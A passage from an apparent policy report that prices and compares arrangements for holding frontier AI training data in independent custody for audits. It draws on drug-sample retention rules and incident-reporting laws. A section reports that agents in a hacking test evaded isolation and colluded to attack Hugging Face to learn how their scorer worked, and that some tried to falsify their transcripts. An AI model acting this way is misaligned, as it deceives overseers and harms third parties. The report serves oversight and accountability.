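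Moving the data costs little by comparison. According to AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page, uploads from the internet are free, and the download rate in one example is $0.09 per gigabyte. At that rate, moving the text to another provider would cost $8,100. Restoring an archive copy of the text by the slowest method would cost $225, plus storage of the temporary copy at the standard rate. Moving 10 petabytes to another provider would cost up to $900,000, though AWS negotiates prices for transfers that large.

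AWS also bills for an extra 40 kilobytes per archived file. If the custodian stored Olmo 3's 3.15 billion web documents as separate files, this overhead would total 126 TB, more than the Qwen2.5 text. Packing the documents into large files avoids the problem.

Checkpoints can take up more space than the training text. A full checkpoint holds each weight and two running averages for it, or about 12 bytes per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that is 840 gigabytes per checkpoint. A thousand of them would fill 840 terabytes and cost about $300,000 to archive in three copies for ten years.

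### People

Keeping one security guard or analyst on duty at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. The custodian might also employ three security engineers, four output checkers, four data engineers to help auditors, two lawyers and two managers. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, including taxes and office space, these 20 people would cost $5 million a year, or $50 million over ten years. Outside lawyers and security tests might add $1 million a year.

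The number of checkers depends on the number of users. UK Biobank thought it would need 80 checkers, which would cost $20 million a year at the same assumed rate. It chose to buy software instead. Its tender notice, *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026), values the contract at £2 million before tax, over three years with an option to extend to six. The interface is a separate purchase. The software would rate each export red, amber or green, and use a score for the researcher's credibility to decide how people review the amber ones. A corpus custodian would have too few users to need such a system.

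### Computing

The estimate assumes that an Nvidia H100 processor rents for $2.95 an hour, the 28 November price reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Keyword search needs an index, which the custodian builds once. Indexing 90 TB at the speed of Infini-gram mini would take one large machine about 98 days and cost about $16,000, assuming $7 an hour. Keeping the index in standard storage for ten years would cost another $109,000. Converting the whole corpus into embeddings for searches by meaning would cost about $390,000, based on the speed that Spiesberger and colleagues reported.

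Gradient-based attribution over a whole corpus is far more expensive, because it has to calculate how each example pushes the model's weights. That takes about six operations per weight for every token: two to run the text through the model and four to work backwards from its error. With N weights and D tokens, a full pass takes 6ND operations, about as many as pretraining did. For 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3 70B, this comes to:

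6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, the pass would take 4.4 million processor-hours and cost $12.9 million. On 2,000 processors, it would take about three months.

The rental price is the least certain number here. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week in October as the $2.74 transaction price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), since updated, lists reserved H100s at AWS for $5.97, which would make the pass cost $26 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Prices may now be starting to fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental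 Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of using finished models has fallen while processor rents have risen. A custodian wouldn't benefit much from the cheaper models, because it couldn't send private text to an outside service and would have to run its own models on processors at the higher rents.

Auditors can avoid most of the cost of a full pass.

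| What the auditor processes | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | $12.9 million | Takes months or thousands of processors |
| The whole corpus, with gradients from the last 4 of 80 blocks of layers | $4.7 million | Ignores how examples change the rest of the model |
| The whole corpus, with a stand-in model of 7 billion weights | $1.3 million | The stand-in may have learned differently |
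| A random 1 percent | $129,000 | Misses any particular page 99 times in 100 |
| A million pages of 1,000 tokens, chosen by search | $860 | Can't find pages that the search missed |

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these shortcuts on smaller datasets. Using only the last four blocks cut processing time by about 92 percent and preserved quality. The table uses a smaller saving because the text still has to pass through the whole model once, which is a third of the work. Some of the measured saving probably came from fitting more examples into memory at a time. Using a smaller model lost too much quality, which is a reason not to rely on one as a stand-in.

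In the drug-dose case, I would start with the search and pay for more only if the search failed. A random sample is better for estimating which kinds of source matter than for finding one bad page.

Fine-tuning data costs very little to analyse. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100s, which would cost $24 at the assumed rental price. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Their program calculates the gradients once, compresses them and reuses them for later questions.

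A custodian could do the same after a full pass over the pretraining data. In the very compact format that Reddy and colleagues used, the gradients for 15 trillion tokens, split into stretches of 4,096, would fill about 525 TB. Keeping them in standard storage for ten years would cost $1.4 million, much less than a second pass would cost. But nobody has shown that such strong compression works well at this scale, and Li and colleagues got better results by storing more detail.

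Investigators also need reference models. Training a pair of 8-billion-weight models on 500 billion tokens, like those in *Hubble*, would cost about $98,000. Training ten pairs a year would cost $9.8 million over the decade.

### The total

| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Storing the text and checkpoints | $0.6 million |
| Keyword index | $0.1 million |
| Search by meaning | $0.4 million |
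| One move to another provider and yearly test restores | Under $0.1 million |
| Staff | $50 million |
| Outside lawyers and security tests | $10 million |
| A hundred pairs of reference models | $9.8 million |
| One full attribution pass, with the results kept | $14.3 million |
| **Total** | **About $85 million** |

Staff account for nearly 60 percent of the total cost, and storing the text and checkpoints accounts for less than 1 percent. Even at the AWS rental rate of $5.97 an hour, computing would cost about $47 million, slightly less than staff.

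Custody would cost $8.5 million a year, which is 1.7 percent of the $500 million that Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. If the same staff could serve five developers, each developer's share would be about $3.7 million a year, or 0.7 percent of that $500 million. Another text corpus of the same size would add only about $400,000 for ten years of storage and an index.

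Full attribution passes could replace staff as the largest cost, since four in ten years would cost slightly more than the staff. For a frontier model, one pass might be enough, because a full pass repeats the arithmetic of pretraining. If pretraining cost $100 million, one pass would cost about as much as the staff for 20 years. A method such as MAGIC would cost several times as much as a full pass for every question. Storage could also become the largest cost if the custodian insisted on three standard copies of a 10-petabyte corpus.

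### Costs for developers

Developers would have to pay to prepare each deposit. If that took five engineers three months, at an assumed $1 million a year per engineer, it would cost $1.25 million, which is more than the custodian would pay to store the text for ten years. Developers that already keep good records would spend less, and might find the records useful when their own models malfunction.

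Proving that the deposit is authentic could cost much more. Liu and Sharma found that recording every update slowed the training of small models by up to 19 percent. The same slowdown would add about $19 million to a $100 million training run, more than twice the custodian's annual budget. It could also delay the model's release, which may matter more than the money to a developer in a close race. A regulator could reduce the burden by asking for fingerprints and checkpoints from every run but full recording only for the most capable models.

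Depositing the data need not delay a release. Sending 90 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 20 hours, but sending 10 petabytes would take three months. The developer could send large media files during training or ship them on disks.

Audits could take longer when processors are scarce. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 half the providers it asked for 64 H100s had sold out. Training one pair of reference models on that many H100s would take about three weeks, so an auditor could spend longer finding the processors than training the models. A custodian that owned or reserved a small cluster would avoid this delay, but would have to pay for the cluster even when no one was using it.

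A flat fee would be hardest on small developers. Storing three copies of the 4 TB Metis corpus for ten years would cost about $1,400, far less than an equal share of a large custodian's payroll. Developers that publish their data, as the Olmo team does, already give auditors most of what a deposit would provide, so they should pay nothing. The custodian could copy the public files in case they disappear. A threshold based on training computation would exempt most small teams, but it might also exempt a small model with dangerous skills.

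Many deposits may never lead to an audit. Storage is cheap enough to keep the data anyway, but fewer audits would make each one more expensive. Without a full attribution pass, ten audits a year would cost about $700,000 each, while two would cost about $3.1 million each because the custodian would still have to pay its staff. A custodian that expected few audits could hire fewer data engineers and checkers and bring in vetted contractors when a case began, but it couldn't safely staff security this way.

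### Ways to pay

Depositor fees would make developers pay for the risks they create, but would also make the custodian dependent on the companies under investigation. If deposit were voluntary, a developer could threaten to take its fees elsewhere after an unwelcome audit. If the developer went bankrupt, the fees would stop while people might still be using its models. To avoid both problems, the custodian could charge at the time of deposit for ten years of storage and the keyword index, with no right to withdraw the money later. This would come to about $700,000 for the text and checkpoints in this estimate.

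A compulsory levy is better for running costs, because no single developer could withhold it. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, similarly gets its money mainly from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, rather than from the accounting firms it inspects. A levy based on training spending would spare small teams, but it would give developers a reason to shift spending into categories it didn't cover. Governments would still have influence. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the PCAOB's budget each year, and a legislature could lower an AI levy if the industry lobbied for a cut.

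Public funding would make the custodian less dependent on the industry but leave it exposed to cuts like those at the US Education Department's statistics centre. Public money would be most useful for setting up the custodian before the first levy is collected, and for investigating developers that have gone out of business.

User fees couldn't support a custodian. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* reports that the National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 for a project in the secure labs, and may add $1,800 to process a researcher's security status. These fees often don't cover the full cost. At $4,800 per project, a corpus custodian would need 1,250 projects a year, about five times as many as the ONS enclave starts, to pay for its staff, outside lawyers and security tests. The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its own data. Its partner institutions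 reimburse it for a lab administrator and output checks, and may pass the cost on.

Higher fees would also discourage the audits that developers least want. A patients' group that suspected a model of giving dangerous advice might be unable to afford even one pair of reference models. The levy should therefore pay for any investigation that a regulator or court approves, including its computing costs. The custodian could still charge companies to use the enclave for commercial research, as long as safety investigations took priority.

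The levy should also fund a reserve of about two years' running costs, $12 million in this estimate. That would give the custodian time to find other funding, or to transfer the deposits safely, if a government cut off its income after an embarrassing audit.

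## Who should hold the corpus, and would less than full custody do?

A custodian with its own staff and computers would cost about $8.5 million a year for one deposit, and a cheaper arrangement might achieve much of the same purpose. The developer could hand over only documentation. It could also keep the data and publish fingerprints of it, or keep a sealed copy while someone else holds the keys. If none of these were enough, a copy would go to an outside nonprofit, university or government institute.

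| Arrangement | Could the developer change the evidence later? | What could auditors examine? | What could leak? | Whom could a government press for data? | What if the developer goes bankrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | Yes, since it writes all of it | The developer's own description | Very little | The developer, for any data it still has | The documents survive if a regulator has copies |
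| Developer keeps the data and publishes fingerprints | Not unnoticed, but it could delete the data | Whatever it agrees to show | No extra copy exists | The developer | A buyer or creditors control the data |
| Sealed copy at the developer, keys outside | Not unnoticed, but it could destroy the copy | The whole deposit, if the developer keeps the disks working | Little, until an audit opens the copy | The developer and the keyholders | The keys survive, but the disks may not |
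| Nonprofit or university enclave | No | The whole deposit | A second full copy, perhaps next to other developers' | The custodian, mostly through the courts | The deposit survives while the money lasts |
| Government institute | No | The whole deposit | A second full copy, perhaps next to other developers' | The institute, sometimes without a court | The deposit survives while the government pays |

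None of these arrangements proves that the corpus was genuine to begin with, which takes commitments made during training.

Nobody appears to have argued in print for putting a complete frontier corpus in outside custody, so the cases below for sealed copies, nonprofits and government institutes are partly inferred from writing about audits in general. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) comes closest. It proposes legally requiring developers to disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a government auditor once a model passes a certain size. Companies that sell training data would have to disclose theirs too, which would help the auditor check that the developer had acquired its data legitimately.

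The proposal is unclear about whether developers must hand over the data itself. The paper's introduction says the datasets would go to a "third-party evaluator" and doesn't mention government. But under the paragraph on implementation, developers would provide only facts about the data, such as its size, sources, composition and filtering, which they could do with documentation alone.

### Documentation and its limits

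Documentation costs little, exposes nobody's private text and is short enough for a regulator to read. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need new expertise to evaluate large volumes of complex data, and few regulators could do much with 90 terabytes today. A standard form from every developer would at least show which of them trained on users' conversations.

Orr objects that documentation also leaves out the reasons behind a developer's choices, which makes the choices hard to contest. One of his examples is the web crawlers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers decide which pages to collect first, and research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions.

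This objection applies to custody as well. A page the crawler never visited leaves no trace in the corpus, even among the rejected data. To study such gaps, an auditor would need the crawler's code and the list of addresses it had yet to visit, so a deposit should include both. But a developer's reasons for its choices matter more for some audits than for others. An auditor doesn't need them to count leaked test questions or look for the page with the dangerous drug dose.

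### Can more testing make up for less access?

An auditor who gets only documents could try to compensate by testing the model more thoroughly. Goyal and colleagues measured how far auditors can trade one resource for another by varying how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a program the auditor could train to interpret the results. They use "data" to mean the queries, not the training corpus, and leave access to training data for future work.

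In one task, the auditor estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. With a reasonably large program, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, probably because the outputs already contained what the auditor needed.

The auditor's level of access mattered far more when the audited company cheated. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Detection improved with access to the model's raw scores, and improved again with access to its internal layers.

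The last task was to detect when language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters were lying. With 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internals, the detector scored 0.90 on average, where guessing would score 0.5. With 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and the same access, it scored 0.98. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie it hadn't trained on, even with full access and all the conversations.

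These results suggest that extra testing can replace access when the model's output contains the answer. More questions would show how often a model recommends the dangerous dose but, as with the swapped responses, they wouldn't identify the page it learned the dose from. This extrapolates from small classifiers and one set of lies, but it fits the earlier evidence that membership inference works poorly for single documents.

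### Leaving the data with the developer

If the developer keeps the corpus, there is no second copy to steal, and published fingerprints of the files let an auditor check later that nobody has changed them. Brundage and colleagues make perhaps the best case for auditing material that stays with the developer. They argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so private auditors should examine them in depth and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

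They recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. They recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. Fingerprints would supply only part of the evidence for that, because the levels also cover a company's security, staff and decisions.

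Developers object even to this much access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the developers' main concerns. Visitors could leak trade secrets, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising an evaluation takes staff time, and a long one could interfere with a release. Some evaluations are very short as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

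Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with methods that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and one employee who deals with the evaluators. The highest of their three levels of access combines full access to the model with comprehensive information about it, and they list information about training data among what a company could share. Hurel and colleagues describe a deadlock when nobody agrees on such safeguards, in which developers restrict access because of security concerns and evaluators then lack the information they need to do good work.

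### The Hugging Face inquiry

A recent case shows how much an audit depends on the developer when the evidence stays on its premises. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

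Goyal and colleagues use the inquiry to show how little authority outside auditors have. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation, but OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

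METR's own account is more favourable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the researchers back twice when they reported gaps in the evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later got a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. They report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

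All of this depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose during training, the question a deposit would help most to answer. OpenAI had said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. With the saved transcripts and scores, an auditor could check whether agents that used the boards earned higher rewards.

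The incident also showed the danger that a developer's own models may tamper with records kept on its systems. Agents worked on ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found faked commands, apparently small experiments, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had administrator rights over machines that ran the software they used as a message board. OpenAI copied the board's contents for the investigators on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had been sending a daily copy to an outside body, the investigators could have compared that copy with the one they received.

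### Why drug laboratories keep the samples

US drug regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually has to show that it is bioequivalent to the brand-name version, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount at the same rate. Some companies cheated, in at least one case by submitting the brand-name drug for testing as their own. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded in 1990 with an interim rule on keeping samples of the tested drugs, which it made final in *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993).

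The sponsor, the company seeking approval, sends the drugs to a testing laboratory. The laboratory chooses at random what to test and what to hold in reserve, and the sponsor may not set the reserve aside itself. The laboratory must keep enough for the FDA to run its quality tests five times. If the laboratory or sponsor refuses to hand over the samples, the FDA can refuse to approve the drug or withdraw its approval. The FDA's *Retention Samples* gives a five-year retention period for generic drugs. A laboratory may store the samples with an independent third party, and must transfer them to one if it goes out of business, according to LegalFix's copy of the regulation, *Section 320.38*.

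One respondent to the FDA's consultation argued that the sponsor was the logical party to keep samples for years, since it had made the drug. The FDA kept the duty to store them with whoever runs the study, so that a sponsor couldn't swap the samples. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the agency had asked in 1990 whether each laboratory should appoint a "sample custodian".

A law on training data could borrow several of these terms. Losing approval is a far stronger penalty than a fine, although it works only where a regulator can block a model's release. The rule on closure would protect a deposit if the custodian shut down. In draft guidance, the FDA also advises laboratories to set the reserve aside before the study starts, because laboratories that relied on leftovers sometimes had too little. Developers should likewise commit to their data before training.

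The analogy with drug testing is weakest on who should hold the corpus. A drug company that does its own testing keeps its own samples. Frontier developers train their own models, so the same rule, applied literally, would leave the corpus with them. The closest equivalent to an outside laboratory is a cloud company whose processors run the training. It could copy the data as it arrived, but some cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve.

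A small sample also represents a batch of tablets better than it represents a training corpus. The FDA now accepts a reserve of 30 units for single-dose products, according to RAPS's *FDA reduces number of samples to retain for BA/BE testing*, because every tablet in a batch is meant to be the same. Documents in a corpus differ from one another, so a sample of 30 pages would probably miss a single page that gave the wrong dose of a drug.

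The rule has also proved hard to enforce. The FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) reports that inspectors often find no reserve samples at the testing site, in many cases because the site has returned them to the sponsor. The sponsor is the site's customer, and a custodian that depended on developers' fees might be just as willing to return their data.

### Sealed copies with outside keys

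With a sealed copy, the developer would encrypt the corpus, keep the encrypted files on its own premises and give the keys to outside organisations. Developers would probably accept this more readily than other forms of outside control, because a thief who broke into a keyholder's office would get no data. The developer would also no longer make some decisions alone. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. If an outside body had held the key, it too would have had a say in whether investigators could query the model.

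But the keys are useless without the disks, and a developer could let the disks fail or provide machines too slow for a serious audit. If the developer went bankrupt, a buyer might wipe the servers before anyone objected. The keyholders would also have to open a random selection of files at the time of deposit to check that the developer hadn't sealed worthless data.

Moving the encrypted disks to an independent warehouse would solve most of the other problems. Three archive copies of a 90-terabyte corpus cost about $32,000 for ten years, which the developer could pay in advance. The keyholders would set up an enclave only when a case required one. This arrangement would work nearly as well as full custody for rare and serious investigations, at a small fraction of the price. It would work badly for urgent or routine searches, because nobody would have built an index or hired staff to run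 them.

### A nonprofit or a government institute

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, including nonprofits, partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. The same argument supports choosing a nonprofit or university as custodian, though they don't extend it that far. Universities already run enclaves for confidential data, and their researchers know how to train reference models. A custodian outside government could also more easily refuse informal requests from police or immigration officers.

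Independence from the industry would be harder to secure. Many AI researchers have worked for a developer or hope to, and some research groups depend on developers' money or free computing. Brundage and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry, and a government-backed nonprofit to oversee auditors. A custodian's staff would need the same rules. The law would also have to require developers to deposit their data, since a charity can't force them to.

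A government institute is the custodian that Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to arguing for. The case starts with a government's power to compel developers to deposit their data. A government can also vet staff for security and authorise them to hold hazardous text. Some governments already have experienced evaluators. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

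However, a government can change its institute's mission. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had set up voluntary testing agreements with developers. In 2025 the government refocused it on national security, including weaknesses and hidden behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. A custodian whose mission changed like this might have little time for an auditor investigating bad medical advice. Governments also buy AI models, so an institute might be slow to help expose a fault in one that the armed forces used. And developers would fear that the data would spread to other departments, as tax and social security records have. The risk ratings by Hurel and colleagues don't measure how serious these dangers are, because their study left out access by regulators.

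A nonprofit named in law and funded by a levy would therefore be the safer custodian for most of a corpus. The exception is the text removed by a developer's weapons filter, which is small enough to store separately. A government institute with vetted staff could hold that text more safely and with less legal risk.

### Corpora that need no custodian

Fully open corpora, such as those of the Olmo models, avoid the question of who should hold the data. An open corpus can be audited more deeply than one held by any custodian, and it is more likely to survive. Anyone can audit it without permission, so the developer can't choose the auditor or narrow the questions. This openness let outside researchers find the ZebraLogic test questions in Olmo 3's training data. There is also no secret copy to steal or seize, and if the Allen Institute closed, other people would still have the files.

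Frontier developers have some good reasons not to publish their training data. It may include licensed newspapers or users' conversations, which they can't lawfully publish. Publishing a complete list of hazardous documents would help the people the filter was meant to hinder. An open corpus also shows every competitor what went into the model, which a research institute can tolerate more easily than a company with investors can. Publication also doesn't guarantee that data stays available. LAION withdrew its list of images after researchers found abuse material through it.

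A developer could still publish part of its corpus. Public datasets supply about 70 percent of the corpus for Motif 3, for example. Its developer could publish the exact version of each dataset, its fingerprint and the filters applied to it, and the custodian would keep a copy only in case the original disappeared. Confidential deposit would cover the rest. This would leave less for a thief to steal and let independent researchers study most of the training data without applying for access.

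### Who could open a deposit, and when

A custody law could specify when deposits may be opened, since a custodian that opened them on every request would soon leak something, and one that waited for a catastrophe would rarely be useful. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors combine regular assessments with extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, and the law could use similar triggers.

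| Trigger | Who could request access | What would open first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model's release | An accredited auditor, on a fixed schedule | Automated searches that return only counts |
| A serious incident | A regulator | Searches for the suspected cause, and the documents they find |
| A near miss, or behaviour that the developer can't explain | A regulator or an accredited auditor | Fine-tuning data, transcripts and rewards |
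| A lawsuit about the model | A judge | The answer to a specific question |
| The developer's bankruptcy | The custodian | Nothing, but it would secure any missing files |

Existing laws define serious incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the definitions. The EU AI Act counts deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act requires notification within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. California's SB 53 has a narrower list, but it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act has adopted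 California's list.

Near misses often fall outside these definitions. SB 53 didn't require the Hugging Face breach to be reported, as Goyal and colleagues point out, though 700 agents had attacked another company. A custody law should therefore cover serious misbehaviour that injured nobody. It should also accept complaints from the public as evidence. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. In the drug-dose case, pharmacists would probably notice the problem before the developer.

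Someone other than the regulator and the custodian should make the final decision, because the regulator wants evidence and the custodian may want to avoid trouble with the regulator or the developer. A judge with technical advisers could do it. After an urgent search for the dangerous dose, for example, the judge who reviewed the search would also decide whether to appoint an auditor. The auditor would get access to the pages found in the search, the related fine-tuning examples and the scores given to the model's answers. If this evidence pointed to other records, the auditor could ask the judge to widen the order. The developer could not limit the auditor's questions in advance, whereas OpenAI did so by agreement with METR.

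The developer should be able to appeal on specific grounds, such as that the auditor has worked for a rival, that the order covers data unrelated to the incident, or that a draft report reveals a trade secret or gets a fact wrong. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct errors without undue influence on the conclusions. An appeal shouldn't halt the audit inside the enclave, or a developer could block the audit by appealing. It could delay publication for a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, unless people were in immediate danger.

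Appeals are difficult when an audit needs secrecy, because a developer can't challenge a search it doesn't know about. The custodian could tell the developer that a deposit was open and under which trigger, but not what the auditor had searched for. An independent lawyer with access to the search records could argue the developer's side until the auditor had secured the evidence. The developer would then get the full order and the draft findings. The judge would make the final decisions about redactions, whereas OpenAI made them in the Hugging Face inquiry. The published report would state where the judge had removed something.
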